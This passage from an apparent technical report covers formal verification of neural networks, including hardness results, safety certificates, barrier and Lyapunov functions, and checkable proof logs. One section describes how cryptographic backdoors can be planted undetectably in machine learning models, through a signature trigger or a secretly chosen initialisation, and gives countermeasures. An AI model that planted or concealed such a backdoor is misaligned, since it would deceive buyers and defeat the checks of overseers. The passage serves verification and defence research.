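Verification can be hard even for shallow networks with few distinct weights. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Encoding a puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses takes 600 ReLUs in that layer. They also showed that three distinct weight values are enough to make the problem NP-hard, as long as one is negative, one is zero and one is positive.

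The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each is either on and passes its input through, or off and returns zero. Once the verifier fixes which ones are on, the network is a linear function, and the question becomes a *linear program*, which computers can solve quickly. A network with 20 ReLUs has about a million on/off patterns, so checking them all is feasible. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one by one.

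Each network in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has 300 ReLUs, arranged in six layers of 50. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS Xu as the field's oldest benchmark. The networks have only five inputs, which rules out most of the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. The first layer's 50 ReLUs make 50 flat cuts, which can divide the five-dimensional input space into at most 2.4 million pieces, and each further layer can divide each piece into at most that many again. This leaves at most about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns, and usually far fewer occur within the inputs that a claim covers. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of ACAS Xu networks in the same paper as their hardness argument.

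### How long a certificate has to be

An unsafe ReLU network always has a short witness. The obvious candidate is an input that leads to a forbidden output. Katz and colleagues used such an input to argue that the problem belongs to NP, but Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument too. Inputs are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues hadn't shown that a suitable one could be written with a reasonable number of digits.

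They closed the gap by using the on/off pattern as the witness. The pattern for 300 ReLUs takes 300 bits, and the recipient only has to solve the one linear program that the pattern defines. A standard theorem about linear programs then guarantees that a violating input with reasonably few digits exists after all. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) notes that the same repair works for a similar proof about comparing two networks.

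A certificate of safety has to rule out every pattern. One step of reasoning can sometimes exclude billions of them at once, but such steps are not guaranteed to exist. In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (1979), Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system for logic as any fast checker that accepts at least one proof of every logical truth and no proof of any other statement. They showed that a system in which every logical truth has a short proof exists only if NP equals *coNP*, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. A proof counts as short if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ.

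The result carries over to neural networks. Unless NP equals coNP, some safe ReLU networks have no short certificate in any proof system. If every safe network had one, one could prove that a 3SAT puzzle has no solution by building its network and presenting the certificate. Every unsolvable puzzle would then have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. The same holds for certificates that two networks behave alike, since *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving this is coNP-complete. A developer who compresses a certified network therefore can't count on a short proof that the compressed version still matches it.

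This limit applies to every prover, however capable. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that a powerful AI will find proofs that people can't. It might, but it can't find a short certificate where none exists. Interactive protocols, in which the checker sends the prover random challenges, are an exception, though the prover may still need exponential time. Nobody has shown, however, that networks trained for useful tasks are among the cases with no short certificate.

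Some of the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues studied are safe but have no short certificate, and others are unsafe but have no short witness of any kind. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, because the verification problem for these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete and EXPSPACE is provably larger than NP.

Where a safety question is undecidable, every sound proof system leaves some safe systems without a certificate. This applies to idealized transformer encoders with unlimited inputs. If every safe encoder had a finite certificate, an algorithm could alternate between trying the next input and checking the next possible certificate. It would eventually find either a violation or a proof, and so would decide an undecidable question.

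### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

In April 2026, Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* claimed a much broader kind of incompleteness, in which no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a certain *Kolmogorov complexity*. A case consists of an input, the system's output and a policy, and it is compliant if the output satisfies the policy. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves.

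The theorem behind this conclusion is correct. For any sound set of axioms and rules, there is a limit on n beyond which nobody can prove a statement of the form "this case complies with the policy and its complexity is greater than n". Suppose instead that such proofs existed for arbitrarily large n. A program could search all possible proofs until it found one for a given n, then print the case that the proof is about. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, and writing down an n of one million takes only 20 bits. For large enough n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits. Yet it prints a case proved to have no description that short, which is a contradiction. Gregory Chaitin used this argument in 1974 to show that there is a limit to how much complexity can be proved.

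Hasan's conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, because a verifier only has to prove that a case complies, not that it is complex, and the theorem doesn't limit proofs of compliance. As a counterexample, suppose the policy is "the commanded speed is at most 2 m/s", and a case consists of a long, noisy camera recording and a command to drive at 1.5 m/s. The complexity of this case may run to billions of bits, but proving that it complies takes one comparison. Compliance with any policy that a program can check in finite time is also provable, however complex the case, because a record of the check is a proof.

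Hasan recommends that each case carry its own proof, which a checker can confirm quickly. This design is reasonable, but it doesn't avoid incompleteness. If a case had no proof under the checker's rules, there would be nothing to attach. Someone could add axioms until a proof existed, but the recipient would then have to trust those axioms. The recommendation works for exactly the cases where compliance is provable, and the fixed verifier can in principle handle those too. Some policies are undecidable, such as one that forbids a system from ever outputting a program that harms its user. The incompleteness is real for these policies, but it follows from Rice's theorem and doesn't depend on how complex a case is.

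### Backdoors that nobody can find

Verification can also fail because a malicious supplier can use cryptography to construct a hard case deliberately, so failure doesn't depend on encountering a rare one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to do this.

One of them adds a check for a digital signature to an existing model. The model gives whatever output the attacker wants if part of the input contains a valid signature, and behaves normally otherwise. Someone who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to notice anything. The construction works for any model and assumes only that unforgeable signatures exist, which most of modern cryptography also assumes. Someone who can read the weights can see the signature check, but still can't produce an input that triggers the backdoor. Such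 an input is a short witness that the network is unsafe, and only the attacker can find one.

The other construction hides the backdoor from people who have all the weights and the training data. The attacker trains the model normally but chooses the supposedly random starting numbers according to a secret pattern. Telling these numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe is hard. This proof covers a learning method called random Fourier features, and Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple ReLU network with one hidden layer. They didn't prove that the backdoor stays hidden in deep networks trained in the usual way.

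Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoored model can be indistinguishable from an honest, robust one, even though a small change to any input can trigger the backdoor. Where this result applies, a fast, sound verifier must answer "unknown" for almost all honest models. If it could certify them as robust, anyone could use it to tell them apart from backdoored models, which a sound verifier would never certify. That would contradict the cryptographic assumption behind the result.

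The verifier still never accepts a backdoored model, so the buyer is protected, but honest suppliers have no certificate to offer. To fix this, suppliers can train with random numbers that the buyer provides, in a way that lets the buyer confirm they were used. An attacker then cannot hide the pattern. Suppliers can also choose a kind of model that is easier to verify.

### Working around the worst case

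Hardness results apply to a verifier that must handle any system it is given. A developer who needs a certificate is in a better position, because they can design the system to be easier to verify.

The most direct approach is to choose a design without the features that make verification hard. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, even if the rest of the network grows. A claim about a language model can be restricted to a maximum length of input and of intermediate steps. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode large counters, since their hardness proof depends on such counters. These restrictions may reduce performance, and nobody knows by how much for the most capable models.

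Over-approximation keeps the network and simplifies the question. Suppose every input to the 400-clause puzzle network can range from 0 to 1. The expression inside the example clause's ReLU simplifies to x₂ − x₁ − x₃, which lies between −2 and 1, so the ReLU and the clause unit each return a value between 0 and 1. The same holds for every other clause, so the sum lies between 0 and 400. This takes one quick pass through the network and proves that the output never exceeds 400 without checking any on/off patterns. It can't determine whether the output always stays below 400, because it ignores that clauses share variables. A verifier that used only this method would have to return "unknown" for that question.

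Fast verification is possible only because the verifier may answer "unknown". The theorems in this section apply to verifiers that must settle every claim. Sälzer and colleagues note that the existing methods for transformers are not complete, so the limits don't directly apply to them. They add that many of these methods aren't sound either, which is a much more serious defect. After an "unknown", the developer can divide the inputs into smaller sets and verify each separately, weaken the claim, or discard the network and train another.

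Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. One way is to penalize ReLUs that switch between on and off within the set of inputs that the claim covers, because a ReLU that is always on or always off adds no cases for the verifier to examine. If 280 of 300 ReLUs are stable in this sense, the number of possible on/off patterns falls from 2³⁰⁰ to 2²⁰, or about a million. Developers still have to run the verifier after training, because the property that training optimizes often differs slightly from the one the verifier checks. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found such mismatches even for simple robustness properties.

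## Proving safety over time in a modelled environment

A bound on a neural network's output, such as the limit of 400 for the puzzle network, covers a single decision. A safety claim may cover thousands of decisions, and each one changes the situation in which the network makes the next. The prover combines the bound with the world model and looks for a property that is true at the start, rules out harm, and, if true before any step, is still true after it. Such a property stays true forever, so the prover doesn't have to trace the system's path through time.

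### A cart on a track

Suppose a neural network has to keep a cart near the middle of a short track. The cart's position x is 0 in the middle, and any position with |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe. At each step the network reads x and moves the cart by u, while a gust of wind w moves it by up to 0.1 in either direction. The world model is

x′ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

where x′ is the next position. The developers trained the network to move the cart a fifth of the way back to the middle, so u should be −0.2x. The network does this only approximately, but a verifier has proved that u lies within e of −0.2x everywhere on the track.

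The next position is then 0.8x, plus an error of at most e, plus a gust of at most 0.1. If |x| is at most r, |x′| is at most 0.8r + e + 0.1, and this is no more than r as long as

r ≥ (e + 0.1)/0.2.

The positions from −r to r then form an *invariant*, a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside.

If e is 0.05, r can be 0.75. A cart that starts within 0.75 of the middle always stays within that distance, regardless of the wind, so it never reaches an unsafe position. If e is 0.11, r would have to be at least 1.05. Some positions within 1.05 of the middle are unsafe, so the proof fails.

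This failure leaves the cart's safety unknown. To drive the cart from the middle to the edge, the network would have to make its largest error 14 times in a row, each time in the same direction as the strongest gust, and the real network may never do that. The developer can often still prove safety by bounding the network's error separately on different parts of the track. Suppose the error reaches 0.11 only within 0.5 of the middle and is at most 0.05 elsewhere. From the inner part, the next position is at most 0.4 + 0.21 = 0.61 from the middle. From the rest of the invariant, it is at most 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, so the invariant holds with r = 0.75.

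The bound on the network's output u needs to capture its direction as well as its size. Suppose the verifier had proved only that u lies between −0.2r − e and 0.2r + e whenever |x| ≤ r. This is true, but it omits that u pushes against x. The prover would have to allow for the network pushing a cart at the right-hand end further right, so |x′| could be as large as 1.2r + e + 0.1. That is larger than r for every r, so no invariant of the form |x| ≤ r would pass.

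The prover needs a bound that depends on x, such as a sloping line. The neural network verifier α,β-CROWN computes such bounds. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives it the network, the world model and the condition to prove as one large function, so that it can track how they depend on each other.

### Safe for thirteen steps

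A prover that can't find an invariant can still analyse the system over a limited time. *Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then repeats the calculation from that set for each later step.

If the cart with e = 0.11 starts within 0.1 of the middle, it stays within 0.29 after one step, 0.442 after two and 0.998 after thirteen. The bound first exceeds 1 at the fourteenth step, so the controller that had no provable invariant is provably safe for thirteen steps. That may be enough for the short, renewable claims that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, if a backup controller can then take over.

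Computing the exact set of reachable states is generally intractable for a neural network in a nonlinear world model, so Li and colleagues use boxes that are guaranteed to contain that set. Each box includes some states that the system can't reach, and the next calculation has to include those states too, so the excess can grow quickly. With the cruder bound of 1.2r + e + 0.1, even the good controller with e = 0.05 appears able to leave the track at the fourth step, although it can never leave.

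### Barrier functions

With several state variables, an invariant may have a complicated shape, and the usual way to describe it is with a function. In one common version, a *barrier function* B meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every next state x′ that the world model allows.

For the cart, B(x) = |x| − 0.75 works. The set of states with B ≤ 0 is invariant and contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones.

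*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes that a system is safe if and only if it has a barrier certificate. The "only if" half has limited practical use. For any safe system, the function B that is −1 at every reachable state and 1 everywhere else is a barrier certificate, but writing it down requires knowing which states are reachable, which is what the prover was trying to find out. The practical difficulty is finding a barrier function simple enough to write down and check.

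The warehouse robot has one. In continuous time, authors often reverse the sign, so that a function h is positive on the safe side. Let

h = d − v²/2b − V·v/b,

where d is the distance to the nearest person, v the robot's speed, b its braking power and V the top speed of people. The two subtracted terms are the first two in the rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved. While the robot brakes, d shrinks by at most v + V metres per second, and the subtracted terms shrink by exactly v + V, so h never falls. If h is positive and the robot is moving, d is positive too, which is passive safety.

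At 2 m/s, with the same brakes and walking speed as before, h is positive only if the nearest person is more than 2.5 metres away. The other 0.53 metres in the rule is the most h can fall during a tenth of a second of acceleration. A robot travelling at full speed one metre from someone isn't touching anybody yet, but it is outside the invariant, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Requiring that h never fall is stricter than necessary. Li and colleagues require only that h change at a rate of at least −αh, for some positive number α. This lets h fall quickly well inside the safe set, but only slowly when it is close to zero. If h starts above zero, it can shrink towards zero but never reach it.

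A *control barrier function* is used when a system's controller is not yet fixed. It requires that in every safe state at least one available action satisfies the condition on h. If actions enter the world model linearly, the verifier only has to try the most extreme ones. Passing this test proves that a safe controller exists, but not that a particular neural network chooses the safe actions, so a buyer should check which of the two claims a certificate supports.

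### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function keeps a system out of unsafe states but allows it to wander among the safe ones forever. Some claims also require it to settle, for example that an aircraft returns to level flight. A *Lyapunov function* V can prove this. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x).

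This has to hold throughout an invariant set that contains the target. The system then approaches the target from any state in that set. For a cart with a perfect network and no wind, V = |x| falls by a fifth at each step, so after ten steps the cart is at about a tenth of its starting distance from the middle.

Wind prevents V from falling to zero. Li and colleagues give a version for this case, in which a disturbance can add at most ν to V at each step. The set of states with V ≤ ρ is still an invariant if ν/κ ≤ ρ. If the network's error counts as part of the disturbance, the cart has κ = 0.2 and ν = e + 0.1, and the condition becomes ρ ≥ (e + 0.1)/0.2, the same formula as before.

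α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but the set where V ≤ ρ is usually curved, so these conditions are checked over a box that surrounds it. A check that V falls throughout the box often fails even when the certificate is valid. Li and colleagues instead use the verifier to prove that, for every state in the box, either V is above ρ, or V falls by enough and the next state is still in the box. States in the corners of the box satisfy the first alternative, so V need not fall there.

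### When harm is unlikely but possible

No invariant can exclude contact in the four-state model of the warehouse robot, because contact has a positive probability. The verifier has to limit that probability instead, and can do so with a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. A supermartingale certificate is a function V with this property that equals 1 at harm and is nonnegative everywhere else. The probability of harm is then at most the value of V at the start.

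For the robot, let V be 0.0012 in an open aisle, 0.012 near a person, 0 when the robot has finished and 1 at contact. Two inequalities need checking:

| State | V now | Expected V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 0.0012 | 0.1 × 0.012 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.0012 |
| Near a person | 0.012 | 0.95 × 0.0012 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01114 |

V never rises in expectation, so a robot that starts in the aisle makes contact with probability at most 0.0012. This bound is slightly above the true probability of 0.0011 and well below the claim's limit of 0.002.

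The average of V over a very large number of deliveries that all start in the aisle is 0.0012 at first and never rises. Each delivery that has ended in contact contributes 1 to the total, and no delivery contributes less than 0. So at any time, at most 0.12% of the deliveries can have ended in contact. The recipient of the certificate doesn't have to run a simulation or solve any equations.

Now suppose the manufacturer can say only that the probability of contact near a person is between 0 and 0.02, and that any increase in it reduces the probability of finishing by the same amount. The certificate must hold for every value in this range. At 0.02, the expected next value of V near a person is 0.95 × 0.0012 + 0.02 = 0.02114, which is above 0.012, so the checker rejects V. No other V could prove the claim, because the true probability of contact in the worst case is about 0.0022.

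The claim tolerates some error in the table. If V is 0.002 in the aisle and 0.02 near a person, both inequalities hold as long as the probability of contact near a person is at most 0.0181. Proving only the required limit, instead of the lowest provable one, gives a certificate that stays valid under larger errors in the world model.

### Proving that the robot also finishes

A bound on contact does not show that the robot delivers anything, since V could stay constant while the robot waits in the aisle forever. Requiring V to fall by some minimum amount at every step rules this out.

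If we raise V in the aisle to 0.0013 and leave it at 0.012 near a person, its expected value falls by at least 0.0001 at each step until the delivery ends. V starts at 0.0013 and can't go below zero, so a delivery takes at most 13 steps on average, and the chance that it never ends is zero. The probability of contact is at most 0.0013. The robot therefore finishes without contact with probability at least 0.9987, which proves the reach-avoid claim with its threshold of 0.99.

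*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) applies the same idea to systems that move continuously under random noise. It scales V differently, to be at most 1 at the start and at least β in unsafe states, and the system then reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β. A guarantee of 95% needs a β of 20, while the robot's limit of 0.002 would need a β of 500. In continuous time, the expected change in V depends on its slope and, because of the noise, on its curvature. Neural networks built from ReLUs have sharp corners where the curvature is undefined, so V needs a smoother network.

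### Certificates for any policy

The calculation for the robot assumed one fixed policy. In a Markov decision process, where the robot can choose between actions, the certificate can include one inequality for each action in each state. Suppose the robot can also slow down near a person. If it does, it makes contact with probability 0.002, returns to the aisle with probability 0.97 and otherwise finishes. With the first V, the expected next value is about 0.0032, which is below 0.012. Both actions satisfy their inequalities, so the bound of 0.0012 holds for every policy that chooses between them. A later software update that changes only the robot's choice of when to slow down would not invalidate this certificate.

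Researchers call this a *fixed-point certificate*, because the exact probabilities of harm stay fixed when one replaces each by its worst expected next value. They are the smallest nonnegative values with this property, and any V that the replacement doesn't raise lies at or above them. One can therefore check a model checker's output with little computation. Model checkers commonly start with zeros and repeat the replacement until the numbers settle. For the robot with its original table, two rounds give 0.001 in the aisle and 0.01 near a person. Both figures are slightly too low, as are those from every later round. The two-round values fail the test, because near a person the expected next value is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01095, which is more than 0.01.

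A certificate for a lower bound must satisfy the reverse inequality and also show progress, as the steadily falling V did above. With the inequality alone, a state in which the robot waits forever could have V = 1, since its expected next value is also 1, and this would appear to prove that the robot is certain to finish.

*Farkas certificates* use a theorem that says either a set of linear inequalities has a solution or one can combine them into an obvious contradiction. This means there is an easily checked witness whether a safety limit holds or fails. If the robot meets the limit of 0.002, the witness is a suitable V. If it doesn't, the witness is a list of how often the robot visits each state during a delivery.

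In the table where contact near a person has probability 0.02, the witness can be 1.1 expected visits to the aisle and 0.11 to a person's vicinity. The checker confirms that the robot can arrive at each state at least this often. The robot starts in the aisle once and returns 0.95 × 0.11 = 0.1045 times on average, which makes 1.1045 visits, more than the 1.1 required. It reaches a person's vicinity 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11 times, as required. Contact therefore has probability at least 0.02 × 0.11 = 0.0022, so the claim is false for this table. Replaying a single delivery that ends in contact could not establish this, because one contact is compatible with any nonzero risk.

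### Learning a certificate from its failures

For four states, a linear program finds V almost instantly. If the state consists of continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, V has to be a formula, and a neural network is a flexible way to write one. One program, the learner, proposes V, and another, the verifier, tries to verify it. When verification fails, the verifier returns a state where V violates the inequality, and the learner adds this counterexample to its training data. This method is called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*.

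To see how the loop works, suppose that the robot's probability of contact near a person can be as high as 0.015 and that the learner first proposes 0.0012 and 0.012.

1. Near a person, the expected next value is 0.0161. The verifier returns this state, and the learner raises V there to 0.018.
2. In the aisle, the expected next value is now 0.1 × 0.018 = 0.0018, which is more than 0.0012. The verifier returns the aisle, and the learner raises V there to 0.0018.
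3. Near a person, the expected next value is 0.0167, which is below 0.018. Both inequalities hold, and the robot meets its limit of 0.002.

The first proposal failed even though the claim was true, so here too a rejection means only "unknown".

With infinitely many states, repairing one counterexample often creates another nearby, and the loop may never end. Li and colleagues report that the method typically needs specially designed starting values and may produce networks that are hard to verify. In an alternative called *certified training*, the verifier divides the state space into cells and computes a guaranteed bound on the worst violation in each, and training reduces these bounds directly. For a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone, certified training can produce a network that takes a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

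Kong and colleagues go further, using a training loss that adds up the worst possible violations over all the cells. When the loss reaches zero, the inequalities hold everywhere and V is valid. The program periodically splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass easily. The same loss can train the controller together with V, which steers the controller towards behaviour that is easy to certify. If the loss doesn't reach zero within the time limit, the method produces no certificate. The cause may be the controller, the shape of V or the size of the cells.

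### Each extra variable is expensive

Kong and colleagues measured how the cost grows on a family of random processes called geometric Brownian motion, to which one can add variables without changing the form of the equations. For each size they trained a certificate that the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 95%:

| State variables | Cells | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
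| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method, which trains V first and verifies it afterwards, ran out of memory at three variables. The newer method's run time grew about 8,000-fold from two variables to five, or roughly 20-fold per variable. At that rate, ten variables would take more than ten thousand years. This estimate extrapolates from only three increases, but faster computers alone are unlikely to make ten variables practical.

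Training takes longer when the dynamics are more realistic, even with the same number of state variables. For a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, training a controller and a certificate together took about 23 hours. The certificate guarantees a 95% chance of a safe transition from near-hover to forward flight. The controller always succeeded in simulation, so the true risk may be far below the 5% that the certificate allows.

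For larger systems, Kong and colleagues offer a faster method that checks the inequalities only at randomly sampled states. With ten variables and a million samples, it took 94 seconds. If the samples are uniform, the result shows with 99.9999999% confidence that the inequalities hold everywhere except in a region that makes up at most 0.013% of the state space. In ten dimensions, a cube of this volume extends across 41% of the range of every variable. The result doesn't limit what happens inside this region, and the system might pass through it on every run. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker. A recipient can't use it to bound the probability of harm without further evidence about the region.

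These methods often adjust the controller until a proof succeeds, which a regulator who receives a finished product can't do. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) looks for invariants of fixed controllers. Its method trains a second, invertible neural network to distort the state space so that an irregular invariant becomes a cube. α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the system maps every state in the cube back into it.

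Song and colleagues found an invariant for each of the 45 controllers they tried. Twenty balance a pendulum (two state variables), twenty balance a pole on a moving cart (four), and five fly a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically (six). The controllers are tiny, with 128 neurons each for the pendulum and the pole and 24 for the aircraft. A competing method found no invariants, but it was designed to adjust the controller, and Song and colleagues had to disable that part.

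A 100% success rate doesn't show how useful the invariants are. The proof applies only if the system starts inside the invariant, so the invariant's size matters. Compared with the size experts had specified for each application, the median invariant had 73% of the volume for the pendulum and 39% for the pole, but only about 0.02% for the aircraft. The typical aircraft invariant is slightly wider than the experts wanted along the first two of the six variables, so it must be very thin and run diagonally through the space. A pilot could hardly be sure of starting inside it. Someone must also check separately that an invariant contains no unsafe states, because otherwise it doesn't prove safety.

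### Building a proof from parts

If a ten-variable system consists of two parts with five variables each, proving something about each part separately could take days instead of millennia. But the parts affect each other, so each proof has to assume something about the other part. *Assume-guarantee reasoning*, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1985, makes these assumptions explicit. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), funded by ARIA, develops a general theory of such reasoning.

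Each part comes with an invariant, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Its proof shows that if the state is in the invariant and the input meets the assumption, the next state is also in the invariant, and that every state in the invariant produces an output that meets the guarantee. One can then combine the parts without looking inside them again. Given how they are connected, their guarantees and the assumption about the outside world must together imply every part's assumption and the guarantee for the whole system.

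Suppose the pushes on the cart come from a vibrating motor instead of the wind. At each step, the motor's vibration m changes to m′ = 0.5m + d, where d is an outside shock of size at most 0.05. If |m| is at most 0.1, then |m′| is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so |m| ≤ 0.1 is an invariant. The push then stays within 0.1, which is the limit assumed in the cart's proof. The combined system is therefore safe if the cart starts within 0.75 of the middle and the vibration starts within 0.1.

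The argument is valid even when two parts influence each other, although it looks circular because each proof relies on the other's conclusion. Each proof uses what holds at the current step to establish what holds at the next. Both invariants must hold at the start, and the proofs then show that they hold at every later step.

Lyapunov functions are harder to combine, because one part can feed energy into the other. Suppose V₁ falls at a rate of V₁ per second. V₂ would fall at a rate of V₂ on its own, but the first part's output can push it up at a rate of up to k·V₁. The sum V₁ + V₂ then falls at a rate of at least (1 − k)·V₁ + V₂. If k is 0.5, the sum is a Lyapunov function for the whole system. If k is 1.5, the sum may rise, and the proof fails even though the system is stable, since V₁ decays to zero on its own. Dividing V₂ by three reduces k to 0.5 and makes the proof work. Capucci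 and Myers express this requirement as a condition on *slack*, which measures how much of the decrease in V the connections between the parts use up.

In their theory, a certificate for a simpler system also carries over to a more detailed one if the simpler system reproduces the detailed one's behavior. *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) combines certificates in another way, by merging several into one, such as a barrier function for keeping a system safe and a Lyapunov function for bringing it to its target.

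When a proof is divided, each part has to tolerate everything the other's guarantee allows, including combinations that never occur. For example, if the motor only ever pushed the cart towards the middle but its guarantee limited only the strength of the push, the proof would also have to cover pushes away from the middle, and it could fail even though the system is safe. Choosing good assumptions is therefore much of the work, and Capucci and Myers leave practical tools for it to future research. They also plan to extend the theory to supermartingale certificates, which the warehouse robot's manufacturer would need to certify its parts separately and still limit the probability of contact.

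## Producing a certificate and checking it independently

By the time a prover finds a proof, it has usually tried and abandoned many others. The certificate leaves out the failed attempts and records only the steps that a recipient needs. To be auditable, it should meet these conditions:

- Its format is public, so that anybody can write a checker for it.
- The checker is short enough for a person to read, or simple enough to prove correct.
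- Checking costs much less than searching, because a regulator may not have the developer's computers.
- It covers every case, and the checker confirms this.
- At least two checkers written by different people accept it.

Necula and Lee came close to this ideal in 1996 with a checker that ran thousands of times faster than the prover. Certificates for neural networks are further from it.

### Proof logs

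Some of the most mature certificates come from SAT solvers, which are programs for logic puzzles such as 3SAT. If a puzzle has a solution, the solver prints it. If it has none, the solver can write a log in a public format such as LRAT, where each line adds a new clause and lists the earlier clauses that imply it. Take these four clauses, which no choice of a and b satisfies:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
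3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

The log needs only two more lines. Line 5 is "a", derived from clauses 1 and 2. Line 6 is a contradiction, derived from lines 5, 3 and 4.

To check line 5, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then requires b to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false, so a must be true. For line 6, a is true, so clause 3 requires b to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false. The checker never has to search, because each line lists the clauses to use. An older format called DRAT omits these references, so its checkers take longer because they have to find the clauses themselves.

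SMT solvers handle problems that combine logic and arithmetic, and several can write proofs in the Alethe format. Each proof step lists a rule and the earlier steps it depends on. A linear arithmetic step also includes a list of multipliers. Certificates for ReLU networks rely mainly on the same kind of multiplier.

### Adding inequalities until they contradict each other

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) returns the absolute value of x. To prove that y stays below 1.2 for every x from −1 to 1, the prover assumes that y ≥ 1.2 for some x in that range and looks for a contradiction.

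Over this range, the graph of a ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints. This gives two linear bounds:

ReLU(x) ≤ ½ + ½x

ReLU(−x) ≤ ½ − ½x

Multiplying each bound by 1 and adding them cancels the x terms and leaves y ≤ 1. Together with the assumption, this gives 1.2 ≤ 1, which is false, so no input violates the claim.

The certificate consists of the two bounds and their multipliers. The checker confirms that both bounds are valid for a ReLU on this range, that neither multiplier is negative (a negative one would reverse its inequality), that x cancels, and that the final statement is false. The checker only has to multiply and add, while the prover may have had to solve a linear program to find the multipliers.

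This is a Farkas certificate, like those that bound the robot's probability of contact. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that with d variables, such a certificate never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many inequalities the verifier has generated. The variables include the input and output of every ReLU, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs has a little over 600 variables, and one contradiction needs at most about that many nonzero multipliers.

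### A network that needs two cases

Straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose. The network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

is a limiter of the kind that might sit between a controller and a motor. It returns x, but never less than 0 or more than 0.5. The claim is that y stays below 0.6 for x from −1 to 1.

At x = 0.5, the straight-line bound allows ReLU(x) to be as large as 0.75, although its true value is 0.5. The other ReLU can be 0, so the inequalities permit y = 0.75. They have a solution, which means that no multipliers can turn them into a contradiction. The prover therefore splits the problem according to whether the first ReLU is on or off:

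| Case | Facts to add | Result with y ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU off (x ≤ 0) | ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ 0 | 0.6 ≤ 0 |
| First ReLU on (x ≥ 0) | ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ x − 0.5 | 0.6 ≤ 0.5 |

The certificate is now a small tree. Its root records the split, and each of its two *leaves* contains the multipliers for one case. The second ReLU needs no split, because simple lower bounds on it are good enough.

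Each leaf needs a correct proof, and the leaves together must cover every input. If a dishonest prover replaced the second case with x ≥ 0.1, both leaves would still pass, but neither would cover inputs with x between 0 and 0.1. The checker prevents this by accepting only splits into the on and off cases of a ReLU in the network. Each case can be split again, so a tree may have an enormous number of leaves.

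### Certificates from Marabou

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks, to produce proof trees. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could supply a proof when it found no counterexample.

The main difficulty was recording how each bound was derived. During a search, Marabou may tighten the bounds on its variables thousands of times, each time using earlier bounds, and many of the new bounds never contribute to the final contradiction. Storing a proof of every step would waste a lot of memory. Isac and colleagues instead store two lists of multipliers for each variable, one that justifies its current lower bound and one that justifies its current upper bound. Both lists refer directly to the equations and bounds that the current case started with.

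When Marabou derives a new bound from old ones, it combines their lists in the same way and overwrites the previous list. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, subtracting one list from the other gives the multipliers for that leaf. Memory use depends on the size of the problem, not the number of steps.

Some deductions about ReLUs don't reduce to a sum of inequalities. For these, the certificate contains the name of a rule, such as "if the output is at most 5, the input is at most 5", and a proof that the rule's condition holds. The checker accepts only rules on a fixed list.

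Isac and colleagues tested proof production and checking on 45 ACAS Xu networks, with four properties for each. Marabou proved 113 of the 180 claims, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 of these leaves, or about one in 19,000.

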